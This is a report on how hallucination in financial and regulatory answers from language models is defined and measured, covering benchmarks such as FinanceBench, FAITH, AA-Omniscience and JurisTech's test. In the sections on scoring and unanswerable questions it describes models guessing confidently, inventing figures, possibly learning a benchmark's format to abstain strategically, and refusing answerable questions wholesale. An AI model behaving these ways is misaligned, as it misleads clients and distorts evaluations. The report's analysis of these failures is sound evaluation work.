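# Testing large language models for hallucination in financial and regulatory answers

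## What counts as a hallucination in a financial answer, and what a test suite contains

Banks, insurers and investment advisers use large language models, programs that learn to write fluently from huge collections of text, to look up figures in company accounts and explain financial rules. Some of the answers contain statements that the evidence does not support, written in the same confident tone as the rest. Researchers and regulators call these statements hallucinations. FINRA, which supervises American brokerage firms, defines them in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) as inaccurate or misleading information that a model presents as fact, and warns that misread rules and inaccurate client or market data can affect decisions. A firm or research group measures how often a system hallucinates by asking it a set of questions and scoring the answers. A test suite consists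 of the questions, their accompanying documents, the reference answers, the scoring rules and the format for reporting results.

In an invented example, an analyst asks a bank's system for the 2025 operating margin (operating income divided by revenue) of Norhaven Securities and for the capital rule that applies to the firm. The system answers that the margin was 21%, up from 15% in 2023. It adds that Article 112 of the capital rule sets Norhaven's minimum capital at a quarter of its annual fixed costs, and that an auditor must confirm the amount every month.

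The analyst checks the answer against its sources. Norhaven's annual report gives revenue of $400 million and operating income of $72 million, so the margin is 18%. The 15% in the answer is the real figure for 2024. Only one of the five statements is correct, that the capital rule sets the minimum at a quarter of fixed costs. The rule has only 66 articles, and none of them mentions a monthly confirmation.

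### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Suppose the bank gave the model the annual report but not the capital rule. The 21% and the misdated 15% are then intrinsic hallucinations, statements that contradict or misrepresent the documents the model had. The claims about Article 112 and the monthly audit are extrinsic hallucinations, false or unsupported statements about the world that a checker must judge against outside facts. If the bank had also supplied the rule, those two claims would be intrinsic. A test suite therefore has to record which documents the model had, because the label depends on them.

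Both terms come from older work on tasks such as translation and summarisation, which always had a source text. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023) explains that, in that usage, an extrinsic hallucination is a statement that the source can neither confirm nor contradict, and it may well be true. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) instead divides the field into factuality, meaning agreement with the world, and faithfulness, meaning agreement with the user's instructions and documents.

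*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead judges extrinsic hallucination against the model's training data. In its example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked about the latest Summer Olympics and names Tokyo. The answer is out of date but consistent with the training data, so it does not count as a hallucination. By the same reasoning, a model that recites a capital rule repealed last year does not hallucinate either. This distinction makes sense for someone repairing a model, but it is much less useful to a compliance officer, who usually cannot inspect the training data and whose client receives the wrong rule either way. For financial answers, it is more practical to check against the facts in force on the date of the question.

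### Four kinds of error

The Norhaven answer contains an error of each main kind that a financial test suite has to look for. The 21% is an error in a figure. Other examples of this kind are reporting thousands as millions and calculating a ratio from the wrong pair of numbers. A checker can identify these errors by finding the correct figure in the accounts or redoing the calculation.

Attaching the 15% to 2023 is an error of period, and attaching a competitor's margin to Norhaven would be an error of entity. These errors are easy to miss in a quick check because the number does appear in some company's accounts. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a public test suite built on the reports of American companies, includes an answer in which the model found two revenue percentages correctly, 70% and 65%, but swapped their years and so reported a fall as a rise.

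The reference to Article 112 is a citation error. It is easy to catch because anyone who opens the rule will see that the article doesn't exist. A reference to a real article on the wrong subject takes longer to catch because someone has to read the article.

The monthly audit is an example of a false regulatory claim, which states an obligation, threshold, exemption or deadline that the rules do not contain. The checker has to read the rule and its amendments and decide whether they bind this type of firm on this date, because the claim can't be checked against a table cell. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Beyond Binary Detection* that a checking program gives false comfort if it reliably catches altered numbers but misses an invented obligation.

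Published classifications are often more detailed than this. *FRED* (2025) extends a general list of error types with temporal and numerical errors for finance. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) sorts the claims in an answer into numerical, temporal, entity, comparative, regulatory and computational ones, and Chen and colleagues use nine categories. Much of the extra detail is about whether the model had to copy a number, compare two numbers or calculate a new one.

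### The dispute over what the word covers

Almost everyone would call the monthly audit a hallucination, but the 21% is harder to classify. The annual report might also list an "adjusted" operating income of $84 million, which leaves out restructuring costs. Dividing that by $400 million gives 21%, so the model may have used the wrong row without inventing anything.

Some researchers still count such an error as a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for plausible falsehoods in general, and its example of an intrinsic hallucination is models miscounting the letter D in "DEEPSEEK". In finance, *FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) counts every wrong figure, whether the model had to look it up or calculate it.

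Jiang and colleagues use "hallucination" only for fabricated values, attributes, comparisons and trends, and classify wrong formulas, units, periods, companies and metrics separately. *The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025), a test of everyday calculations, uses the term even more narrowly, as one of eight error categories that covers only invented data, constants or references.

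*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) argues that the choice of definition shapes what a benchmark measures. For one question in the ORCA suite, Herambourg and colleagues asked five chatbots what $50,000 grows to in 18 months at 5% a year, compounded weekly. Two chatbots gave the correct answer, $53,892.27. The other three missed by between $1.82 and $16.38, which the researchers classified as calculation and rounding errors. The hallucination rate on that question is therefore zero by their definition, but 60% if every wrong number counts. Across all 500 questions in the suite, only 42 of which were financial, calculation and rounding made up 68% of the errors, so hallucinations by their definition could account for at most 32%.

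Guo and colleagues use a still wider rule, counting a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicts it or if the system has found no relevant evidence for it. The rule also covers arithmetic and, in effect, any true statement whose source the search missed. The table applies the three rules to the Norhaven answer, assuming the system had only the annual report.

| Statement | Only inventions count | Every false statement counts | Everything the annual report does not support counts |
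|---|---|---|---|
| The margin was 21% in 2025 | no | yes | yes |
| The margin was 15% in 2023 | no | yes | yes |
| Article 112 sets the minimum capital | yes | yes | yes |
| The minimum is a quarter of fixed costs | no | no | yes |
| An auditor must confirm the amount monthly | yes | yes | yes |
| Hallucination rate | 40% | 80% | 100% |

The argument for the narrow sense is that different errors need different fixes. A calculator can fix arithmetic and a better search can supply a missing page, but neither will stop a model from making up an audit duty. If all errors are counted together, a firm can't see which problem it has. The argument for the broad sense is that a reader who sees a wrong margin can't tell what caused it.

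The narrow sense is also hard to apply, because the grader must judge how an error arose, often from only the finished answer. Jiang and colleagues list fabricated years under hallucination and wrong fiscal years under time mismatch, so the grader must tell the two apart. Their own example of the swapped percentages has both a temporal label and a hallucination label. If the answer is just "21%" with no working, making the distinction is nearly impossible. It therefore seems safer to count every false or unsupported statement that the model presents as true, and then break the total down by kind of error. Readers who prefer the narrow sense can then subtract the other kinds, but they couldn't work out the broad total from a count of inventions alone.

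How confidently the model states an error also matters. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reserve the term "hallucination" for confident errors, because a hedge warns the reader to check. They would not apply it if the system had said that it could not find the margin but that it might be about 21%. FINRA's definition also requires that the model present the information as fact. Research papers often use the term more loosely. Kim and colleagues audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought that hallucination and expressed uncertainty should be kept apart, but only four said that their own work had done so. An answer in which the model states that it does not know, or that the documents do not contain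 the answer, is called an abstention.

Kim and colleagues also propose a way to sort confident errors into two types without guessing at their cause. The tester asks the same question in about ten other wordings that add no hints. If the model answers any of them correctly, it had the knowledge but misapplied it, which they call a semantic illusion. If it answers none correctly and never expresses doubt, the error is a confabulation, and the remedy is probably new information. Testing more wordings can reclassify a confabulation as a semantic illusion but not the reverse, so the measured share of confabulations is an upper limit.

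Each test suite has to state its own rule for what counts as a hallucination, because a firm cannot rely on an official definition. A shared AI lexicon for the financial sector includes the term, but the law firm ZwillGen describes the lexicon as an optional tool that does not control regulators' statements or private contracts.

### Filings, search, detectors and judges

Many financial test suites take their evidence from filings, the documents a company must submit to a regulator. In the United States, these include the annual 10-K report, the quarterly 10-Q, and the 8-K, which announces important events between reports.

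Used on its own, a model answers from what it learned in training. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system first searches a store of documents for relevant passages, and the model then answers from those passages.

A detector is a program, often a language model, that checks answers for hallucinations. A firm can place one between the answering model and the user. Its miss rate is the share of hallucinations it fails to flag, and its false-alarm rate is the share of answers without hallucinations that it flags. A judge is a language model that scores answers against written criteria. Testers usually use one because a suite produces more answers than people can read.

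### The parts of a suite

A test suite can detect only the kinds of hallucination that its questions can elicit. For example, a suite that asks only for single figures from a single report can't show whether a model invents obligations. Jiang and colleagues wrote three sets of 2,500 questions: one on details within a single passage, one comparing companies, and one following a company over several years.

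A test suite also contains documents. The tester can give the model the passages that contain the answer or make the system search for them. If the model is given the passages, a wrong answer is the model's error, but if the system has to search, the model may never have received the right page. Jiang and colleagues run their questions both ways, using 2,472 filings from 43 companies.

Each question needs a reference answer, which the scorer treats as correct. If the reference answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses the mark. For *Fin-RATE*, one language model drafted questions and answers, two models checked them against the source, and people reviewed those that passed, recalculating every number and discarding any they could not reproduce. Longer answers also need a list of points to cover. For example, one question asks how two companies described the pandemic in their 2020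 reports. A correct answer must state that Eagle Materials, which makes building materials, treated the harm as a possibility, and that Veracyte, which sells medical tests, reported harm that had already happened.

The scoring rule determines how each answer is marked. For figures, the main choice is how much error to allow. Herambourg and colleagues require a match to the last displayed decimal, so an error of $1.82 on a sum of nearly $54,000 counts as wrong. Guo and colleagues recompute derived figures and allow a difference of 0.5%, which all five chatbots would have met. For prose answers, Jiang and colleagues use three judges, which must rely on the reference answer or the supplied context and ignore outside knowledge. The judges mark each answer correct, partial, incorrect or failed.

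The last part of a test suite is the report, which presents the results to a firm's risk team, the staff who validate models and advise on whether and how the firm may use them. The report has to state which unit it counts. If ten answers contain ten statements each, and one statement in every answer is false, the hallucination rate is 100% by answer and 10% by statement. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting expressions of uncertainty on a separate line, so that they do not make a model look worse.

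### Where the questions come from

Builders of test suites get their questions in five main ways. They can have experts write them, as Herambourg and colleagues did with specialists in each field. They can use a program to hide a number in a real document and have the model restore it from the surrounding text and tables, as Zhang and colleagues do. They can plant errors in sound text and check whether a model finds them; *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) does this with 15 types of error, including incorrect legal references and temporal contradictions. They can reuse questions that firms have sent to regulators, with the regulator's published reply as the reference answer. Finally, they can write unanswerable questions, either by asking about something that does not exist, as Bang and colleagues do, or by supplying passages that resemble the evidence but lack the answer,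 so that the only correct response is to abstain.

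## Questions asked without documents, and questions with no right answer

The simplest way to test a model is to ask it a question without giving it any documents. Any false statement in its answer is then an extrinsic hallucination. Bank staff use models this way when they type a question into a chat window without attaching the filing or rule. These tests also measure abstention, because the best answer to a hard enough question is often "I don't know".

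### Early tests of financial knowledge

*Deficiency of Large Language Models in Finance* (Kang and Liu, 2023) describes an early test of this kind with three tasks. The models first had to expand 192 financial abbreviations and name the companies behind more than a thousand stock symbols. They then had to explain 160 obscure financial terms, which the researchers chose because few people had looked them up. Finally, they had to give a stock's highest or lowest price on a given day, for 70 stocks and four dates in 2022.

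The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, several versions of Meta's Llama, and FinMA, a Llama model with extra training on financial tasks. All of them are now far out of date, so the results are of historical interest.

| Model | Abbreviations expanded correctly | Stock symbols named correctly | Supported facts in explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.5% | 90.4% of those attempted | 81.1% |
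| Llama 2 7B Chat | 74.8% | 16.5% | 64.7% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat with Wikipedia passages | 90.8% | 69.3% | 90.5% |
| Llama 1 7B | 40.5% | 14.3% | 46.3% |
| FinMA 7B | 30.4% | 7.4% | 25.6% |

The scoring affected some of these numbers. An expansion counted as correct only if it contained the full name on the researchers' list. GPT-4 lost a mark for expanding TIF as "time in force" instead of "tax increment financing", although traders use TIF for the length of time an order stays open. A program split each explanation into single claims and checked them against the term's Wikipedia page. About 19% of GPT-4's claims failed that check, but some may have been true and missing from the page.

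The price questions produced the worst answers. The two Llama 2 7B models never gave an exact price, and their average error was over $6,300. Adding sample questions and answers to the prompt cut the average error to $489 for one and $235 for the other, but neither gave an exact price. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 abstained on every price question, which was the right response for a model with no access to price data.

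Kang and Liu then gave the Llama 2 models relevant passages from Wikipedia. With these, the 7B chat model named 69.3% of stock symbols correctly, up from 16.5%, and its explanations improved too. However, the test favoured this method because the list of abbreviations and the pages used to check the explanations also came from Wikipedia.

For prices, the researchers had the models write a query to a market database. GPT-4 wrote every query correctly from the instructions alone, and with one worked example all four models scored 100%. The score measured only whether the query had the right symbol, date and type of price, not whether the model would have reported the returned price correctly.

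FinMA did worse than the Llama 1 model it was built from on all three measures in the table. Kang and Liu suggest that the extra training weakened its ability to follow instructions. A bank therefore can't assume that a model marketed for finance hallucinates less.

In *FinTral*, Bhatia, Nagoudi and colleagues (2024) introduced a "Hallucinations Index" to test the financial model they had built. In each of its 1,129 multiple-choice questions, the model picks the correct definition of a financial term from four similar options. The index is the share of correct choices, so a higher score is better, despite the name. GPT-4 Turbo scored 98% and ChatGPT 95%, while the weakest model, a version of FinMA, scored 28%, close to the 25% expected from random choice. GPT-4 Turbo could search documents, so its score doesn't measure memory alone. The index is also a weak guide to hallucination because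 the model can't abstain and picking out a definition is easier than writing one.

### Three ways to count the same errors

GPT-4's 90.4% accuracy on stock symbols excludes the 42.3% of symbols on which it abstained. Across all symbols, it named about 52% correctly and 6% incorrectly. The Llama figures in the same column cover every question, so they are not directly comparable with GPT-4's.

The same problem arises with hallucination rates. Suppose a system answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 30 incorrectly, and abstains on 10. Its hallucination rate is 30% of all questions, 33% of the 90 it attempted, or 75% of the 40 it did not answer correctly. The table compares this system, A, with system B, which abstains more often and answers fewer questions correctly.

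| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 20 |
| Abstentions | 10 | 60 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 30% | 20% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempts | 33% | 50% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 75% | 25% |

A firm can use the share of all questions answered falsely to estimate how many false answers to expect from a given number of queries. A user who wants to know how likely an answer is to be wrong needs the share of attempts that are false. System A is better by that second measure, although it looks three times worse than B in the bottom row, which measures how readily a system guesses when it doesn't have the right answer.

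The share of attempts is probably the most useful of these rates for staff who act on the answers. A test report should still give the number of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, because a reader can calculate any of the rates from them.

### Why some scoring rules reward guessing

Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues argue that this encourages models to guess. A model that knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions scores 60 if it abstains on the other 40. If it picks at random on those 40, it gets about 10 right and scores about 70, but it also makes about 30 false statements. Selecting models by score therefore favors those that guess.

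Subtracting a point for each wrong answer reverses the order. The model that abstains still scores 60, while the one that guesses scores 60 + 10 − 30 = 40.

The size of the penalty determines how sure a model should be before it answers. If its chance of being right is *p* and a wrong answer loses *k* points, an attempt scores *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than the zero for abstaining only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). This threshold is 33% with a penalty of half a point, 50% with one point and 90% with nine points. A firm that considers a false capital rule much more harmful than a missing answer should therefore set a penalty well above one point.

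A penalty does not make an existing model more cautious unless the tester states it in the prompt. Even then, the model must be able to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Over time, penalties can influence which models developers build, because a model that guesses no longer gets the best score.

### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, uses a one-point penalty in its test of factual knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in six domains, including business and law. A program using GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out easy and ambiguous ones. Each question calls for a short, exact answer such as a name, date or amount. The models get no documents or tools, and the prompt states that admitting they don't know is better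 than giving a wrong answer.

The business domain does not correspond exactly to banking or financial regulation. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) used about 200 finance and law questions from the test's 600 public questions. Artificial Analysis chose the public questions to match the mix of topics in the full set, so finance and law together probably make up about a third of the full set. The correct answer to one of the finance and law questions was December 15, 2022, but the model answered December 15, 2021.

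A grading model marks each answer correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so it ranges from −100 to 100. A partially correct answer counts as zero. The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions that the tested model did not answer correctly, as in the bottom row of the table above.

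The grading of figures is loose by financial standards. In one example from the grader's instructions, $100.2 million counts as correct when the reference answer is $100 million. In another, 28.1 million counts as only partially correct when the reference answer is 28 million.

In the first results, from November 2025, GPT-5 at its high setting answered 39% of the questions correctly and Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36%. But GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it got about 49% of all the questions wrong, and the penalty for wrong answers brought its net score to about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus guessed less and came first with 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero.

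Models have improved a great deal since then. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and 79% of questions answered correctly. The difference between those figures implies that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is still about 57%, because that rate divides the 12% by only the 21% of questions it did not answer correctly.

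Published rates for other leading models vary widely. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) gave a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The calculation leaves out every question the model answered correctly, so 59% is not the share of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers that are false.

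All these rates cover every subject in the test combined. For separate domains, Artificial Analysis publishes net scores rescaled to compare models, so a bank can't get a hallucination rate for finance from them. The ranking of models can also change between domains. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis' announcement of the first results, GPT-5.1 was the most reliable model on business questions, although Claude 4.1 Opus led overall and in law.

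The settings may also matter. The 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon comes from its high-effort setting, in which the model reasons more before answering. The current results show 4% at medium effort, although the revised questions might explain part of the difference. A bank should therefore look up the rate for the setting it plans to use.

The hallucination rate is informative only alongside the share of right answers, because a model that knows very little can also have a low rate. In an older version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that abstained on every question would have a rate of zero and a net score of zero, and Jackson and colleagues point out that this score would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in 2025.

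### Questions that should not get an answer

Testers can measure abstention more directly with unanswerable questions than with difficult factual ones, because a model may happen to know the answer to a difficult question. Some unanswerable questions leave out a fact that the answer depends on. Others contain a false premise, such as a question about the deadline in an article that does not exist. A multiple-choice question can also offer only wrong options, so the model has to reject them all.

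Pawar and colleagues at the American bank BNY used the first two methods in a test that does supply documents. They wrote 30 sets of five questions about the Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk, a company's 10-K report and the EU's AI Act. The last question in each set was meant to be unanswerable, and the correct response was to say that the document did not provide the information. One such question was about total revenue in 2003, although the report is for 2023. Another was about the voting rights of holders of "Dispersed Stock", a share class the researchers made up. The *K-FinHallu* test suite includes unanswerable dialogues for the same purpose.

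Such questions need careful checking. One of the 30 asks what special provisions the AI Act makes for AI in financial services. The Act contains several provisions for financial institutions, including some on quality management and record-keeping, but the reference answer is that the document does not say. A model that found these provisions would lose the mark despite answering correctly.

JurisTech (2026), a company that sells lending software, built a 45-question test. The first 15 are general-knowledge questions with correct answers, which get the model used to answering. The other 30 are multiple-choice questions whose options are all wrong, 15 about science followed by 15 about finance.

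One sample multiple-choice question asks for the return on equity (profit divided by the owners' capital) of a food stall that makes $3,200 a month. The owner has put $15,000 into the business, and three brothers also have a share. JurisTech explains that the question leaves out the owner's percentage of the business, but that percentage isn't needed to work out the return of the whole stall. If the $3,200 is profit and the $15,000 is all the capital, the annual return is 256%. An answer that states those assumptions, gives the 256% and rejects the four options would be more useful than a bare refusal.

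JurisTech tested eight models, once with the instruction "Answer questions:" and once with an instruction to answer truthfully and honestly. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the top rating, "Very Good", both times. With the second instruction, GPT-5.4 rose from "Fair" to "Very Good" and Claude Opus 4.7 from "Bad" to "Fair", but GLM 5.1 fell from "Bad" to "Poor". MiMo V2.5 Pro was rated "Very Bad" both times. It invented interest rates and investment amounts and then calculated with them. The second instruction seems to help some models but is not a reliable safeguard.

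These ratings are rough evidence. JurisTech did not publish counts of wrong answers. It had the models rate one another's anonymised answers, and another model combined the verdicts. It ran each instruction only once, so a change of one grade may be chance. With only 15 finance questions, even a model that answers them all correctly could have a substantial error rate.

The design also makes it hard to tell good judgement from blanket refusal. Grok 4.20 treated all the science and finance questions as unanswerable without examining them individually, and it still earned a "Good". If JurisTech had included answerable finance questions, Grok would have lost marks for doing this. A bank that writes its own test should include both kinds of question and report wrongful abstentions as well as wrongful answers.

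MiMo V2.5 Pro came last in JurisTech's test but had the second-lowest hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience at the time. JurisTech suggests that some models may have learned to recognise the format of AA-Omniscience from its public questions and to abstain when they see it. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models on its public and private questions and found an average difference of only 0.2 points in the net score. Models are therefore unlikely to have gained much by memorising the public questions, but they could still have learned the format, which the private questions share. A simpler explanation is that a model can abstain when it is asked for an obscure fact and told that abstaining is allowed, as in AA-Omniscience, yet answer anyway when it is given a set of options and invited to do a calculation with missing numbers, as in JurisTech's test.

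Neither test measures how well a model reads a document. An earlier JurisTech test used a long financial report with some of the data hidden. GPT-5.4 was the most accurate model in that test, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly, even though Gemini was the most consistent at rejecting impossible questions. A model that readily declines questions it can't answer from memory may still take a figure from the wrong row or year of a filing. The system in the Norhaven example had the annual report and still got the margin wrong.

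## Checking figures against company filings

A wrong figure like Norhaven's 21% margin is the easiest intrinsic hallucination to check, because the correct value is in the filing. Test designers still have to find questions with only one right answer and decide how close a model's figure must be to count as correct.

### FinanceBench

*FinanceBench* (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, 2023) is an early test of this kind that is still widely used. It contains 10,231 questions about American listed companies, each with a reference answer and the text that supports it. One question asks for Boeing's cost of goods sold in 2022, which was $63,078 million.

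Annotators with a finance background wrote 1,323 of the questions, each for a particular company and report. They also asked 25 standard analysts' questions, such as whether the company had paid a dividend in the past year, about each of 37 companies. A program produced the other 7,983. Two annotators copied figures such as revenue and net income from the financial statements, and the program combined these into ratios and filled in question templates.

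Islam and colleagues tested four models in 16 configurations, which differed in the documents the model received and the order of the prompt. They used 150 of the questions and marked all 2,400 answers by hand. They accepted small rounding differences, but marked an answer wrong if its working contradicted the evidence, even if the figure was right. The table shows eight of the configurations.

| What the model had | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
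|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | GPT-4-Turbo | 9% | 3% | 88% |
| Search across all filings | GPT-4-Turbo | 19% | 13% | 68% |
| Search across all filings | Llama 2 | 19% | 70% | 11% |
| Search within the right filing | GPT-4-Turbo | 50% | 11% | 39% |
| Search within the right filing | Llama 2 | 41% | 54% | 5% |
| The filing in the prompt | GPT-4-Turbo | 79% | 17% | 4% |
| The filing in the prompt | Claude 2 | 76% | 21% | 3% |
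| Only the pages with the evidence | GPT-4-Turbo | 85% | 15% | 0% |

In the best-known result, GPT-4-Turbo had to search across all the filings and gave a wrong answer or none to 81% of the questions. It declined 101 questions, answered 20 wrongly and got 29 right. Llama 2 also got 29 right but answered 104 wrongly.

In the last row's test, GPT-4-Turbo was given the right pages, so it did not have to search for them. It never declined to answer, but it got 15% of the questions wrong, and better search alone would not have removed those errors.

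The order of the prompt also mattered. GPT-4-Turbo scored 79% when the question came after the filing and 25% when it came before. The order made little difference when the prompt contained only the evidence pages. A test report should therefore record the prompt's layout, since a bank that uses a different one may get very different results from the same model.

### FinanceBench scores in 2026

The best systems now answer more than 90% of these questions correctly. In *AgenticRAG*, Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini tools for searching a document store repeatedly and reading the results. It answered 92% of the 150 questions correctly, and 94% when the researchers gave it the right page. Having to search therefore lowered its accuracy by two percentage points, compared with 66 points for GPT-4-Turbo in 2023. The search method seems to matter a great deal, because a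 conventional RAG system in the same comparison scored only 24%.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Mint-Agent* that their own financial model, Mint-Ag, scored 91.33%, 1.33 points higher than the best outside model they tested. If they used the 150 public questions, as the scores suggest, that lead is two answers.

FinanceBench no longer distinguishes the leading systems. Islam and colleagues offer 150 sample questions free, and a firm needs a licence for the rest. The free questions have been online since 2023, so newer models may have been trained on them. High scores on these filings also don't carry over to documents of poorer quality. On *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), where models must give figures from scanned US Treasury records, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 64.8% of attempts and Gemini 4 Argon in 60.0%, and many of the wrong answers were one digit off.

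Some of the remaining errors may be in the test itself. Islam and colleagues describe some of the reference answers as contestable. *Provenance beats plausibility, but only if you scope it* (2026), by the training firm Tesseract Academy, reports an audit of the public files, which contain the reference answers in two places. For 15 of the 51 questions with comparable numbers, the two versions differ by a factor of exactly 100, because one file gives a percentage such as 1.9% and the other gives the same value as 0.019. A simple scoring program that used the second file would mark the correct answer "1.9%" wrong.

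The files also count pages from zero, so a tester who doesn't add one to each page number will give the model the wrong page every time.

### Searching the filing for the model's figure

A bank that uses a model in daily work has no reference answers, but it could check whether the figure in an answer appears in the filing. Tesseract Academy tried this on 1,617 of the old FinanceBench answers that contained a figure. The original markers had judged 31.2% of these answers wrong.

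Searching the whole filing caught only 3.6% of the wrong answers. The typical filing contains 1,270 different numbers, so a wrong figure nearly always matches one of them. The misdated 15% in the Norhaven answer would pass this check.

Searching only the page with the evidence, which typically had 69 different numbers, caught 57.4%, but it also flagged about 31% of the correct answers. Many correct figures are ratios or averages that the model has to calculate, so they don't appear on any page. Tesseract Academy then tried excusing any figure that simple arithmetic could produce from the numbers cited. That excused 629 of the 638 answers in question, which made the check useless.

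The check also requires the right page. FinanceBench's annotators recorded it, but a working system would have to rely on the page its own search returned. If that page covered the wrong year or company, a figure copied from it would still pass the check.

### How FAITH builds questions from hidden numbers

A team of trained annotators spent several weeks building FinanceBench. In the FAITH test suite, a program hides a number in a real report. This takes much less labour because the company has already written both the sentence and the answer.

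Zhang and colleagues began with the 10-K reports that S&P 500 companies filed in 2024. From each report they took the management's discussion and analysis, in which managers explain the year's results. A program separated the tables from the text, picked ten sentences at random and searched them for numbers with a unit or scale, such as "$72 million" or "18%".

Each test item hides one number in a sentence. The model receives that sentence, the sentences on either side, and all the tables with the lines that introduce them. It also receives a hint about the type of value missing, such as a percentage or a dollar amount. The model then has to explain its reasoning and fill the gap.

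Suppose Norhaven's report contains the sentence "Our operating margin rose to 18% in 2025." With the 18% hidden, the model has to work it out from the tables. The prompt always asks for a value and does not offer the option of declining to answer, so FAITH measures how often a model gets a figure wrong, but not whether it would have declined if allowed.

A number makes a fair test item only if it meets three conditions. The first is uniqueness, meaning that only one value fits the gap. If a sentence says that revenue increased by some hidden amount, either "10%" or "$5 million" could fit, and the hint shows which is expected. But if Norhaven's tables also list adjusted operating income, both 18% and 21% fit, even with the hint.

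Other test builders have had the same problem. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected version of a general test on long documents, revised 106 of its 1,082 annotations. One question had asked for a company's "total debt", but the filing listed short-term borrowings, current maturities, long-term debt and lease liabilities separately. The answer depends on which of these the reader includes, so the correction names the balance-sheet lines.

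The second condition, consistency, requires the hidden number to agree with the tables. If the table shows operating income of $500 million but the sentence has $500 thousand, a model that reads the table correctly would be marked wrong. Zhang and colleagues guard against this mainly by using 10-K reports, which companies prepare carefully.

The third condition is answerability, which means the model must be able to find or calculate the number from what it receives. For example, it can calculate revenue growth only if it receives the revenue for both years. Most numbers in the text don't meet this condition. In a pilot study, financial experts examined 1,124 numbers from nine companies and judged only 300 answerable from the tables.

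Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether each number was answerable, and kept it only if all three answered yes. Having experts label every number would have cancelled most of the savings. The main test set contains 2,406 numbers that passed this check, from 453 companies.

### Four levels of calculation

FAITH sorts the items by the work they require. The examples in the table refer to Norhaven, and the scores come from the pilot set, where people assigned the levels.

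| Level | Example | Items | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct lookup | Operating income in 2025 | 212 | 96.7% | 93.9% | 66.0% |
| One measure compared across periods or categories | Revenue growth since 2024 | 58 | 91.4% | 87.9% | 36.2% |
| Two measures | Operating margin | 22 | 95.5% | 72.7% | 31.8% |
| Three or more measures, or several steps | Return on capital after tax | 8 | 75.0% | 37.5% | 0.0% |

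GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B got worse with each increase in complexity, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had serious trouble only at the highest level. Zhang and colleagues conclude that complexity is the main influence on reliability. However, the highest level has only eight items here and ten in the main set, too few to estimate an error rate precisely.

In the main set, each model classifies its own reasoning, and an item's level is the most common label among the models that got the number right. An item that no model got right therefore has no level. The published counts for the four levels add up to 2,386, which is 20 fewer than the set contains. Counting those 20 items as wrong reproduces the overall scores of 15 of the 16 models from their scores by level, so they are almost certainly the items that every model missed.

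### Results and scale errors

An answer counts as correct overall only if both its number and its unit match. The models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

| Model | Overall, pilot set | Overall, main set | Number right, main set | Unit right, main set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 95.6% | 95.8% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.0% | 91.9% | 97.8% | 93.1% |
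| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 89.2% | 89.5% | 92.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 31.3% | 70.0% | 71.9% | 92.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.0% | 37.0% | 40.9% | 42.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4 has the highest overall score on the main set, but Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right number more often, and most of the marks it lost were for units. The unit score doesn't distinguish between a missing dollar sign, which seldom misleads anyone, and a missing percent sign, which might.

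Another reason to doubt Claude's lead is that its scores by level imply an overall score of about 92%, not the published 95.6%. No other model has this mismatch. At least one of Claude's published numbers must be wrong, so it is best not to rely on its results by level.

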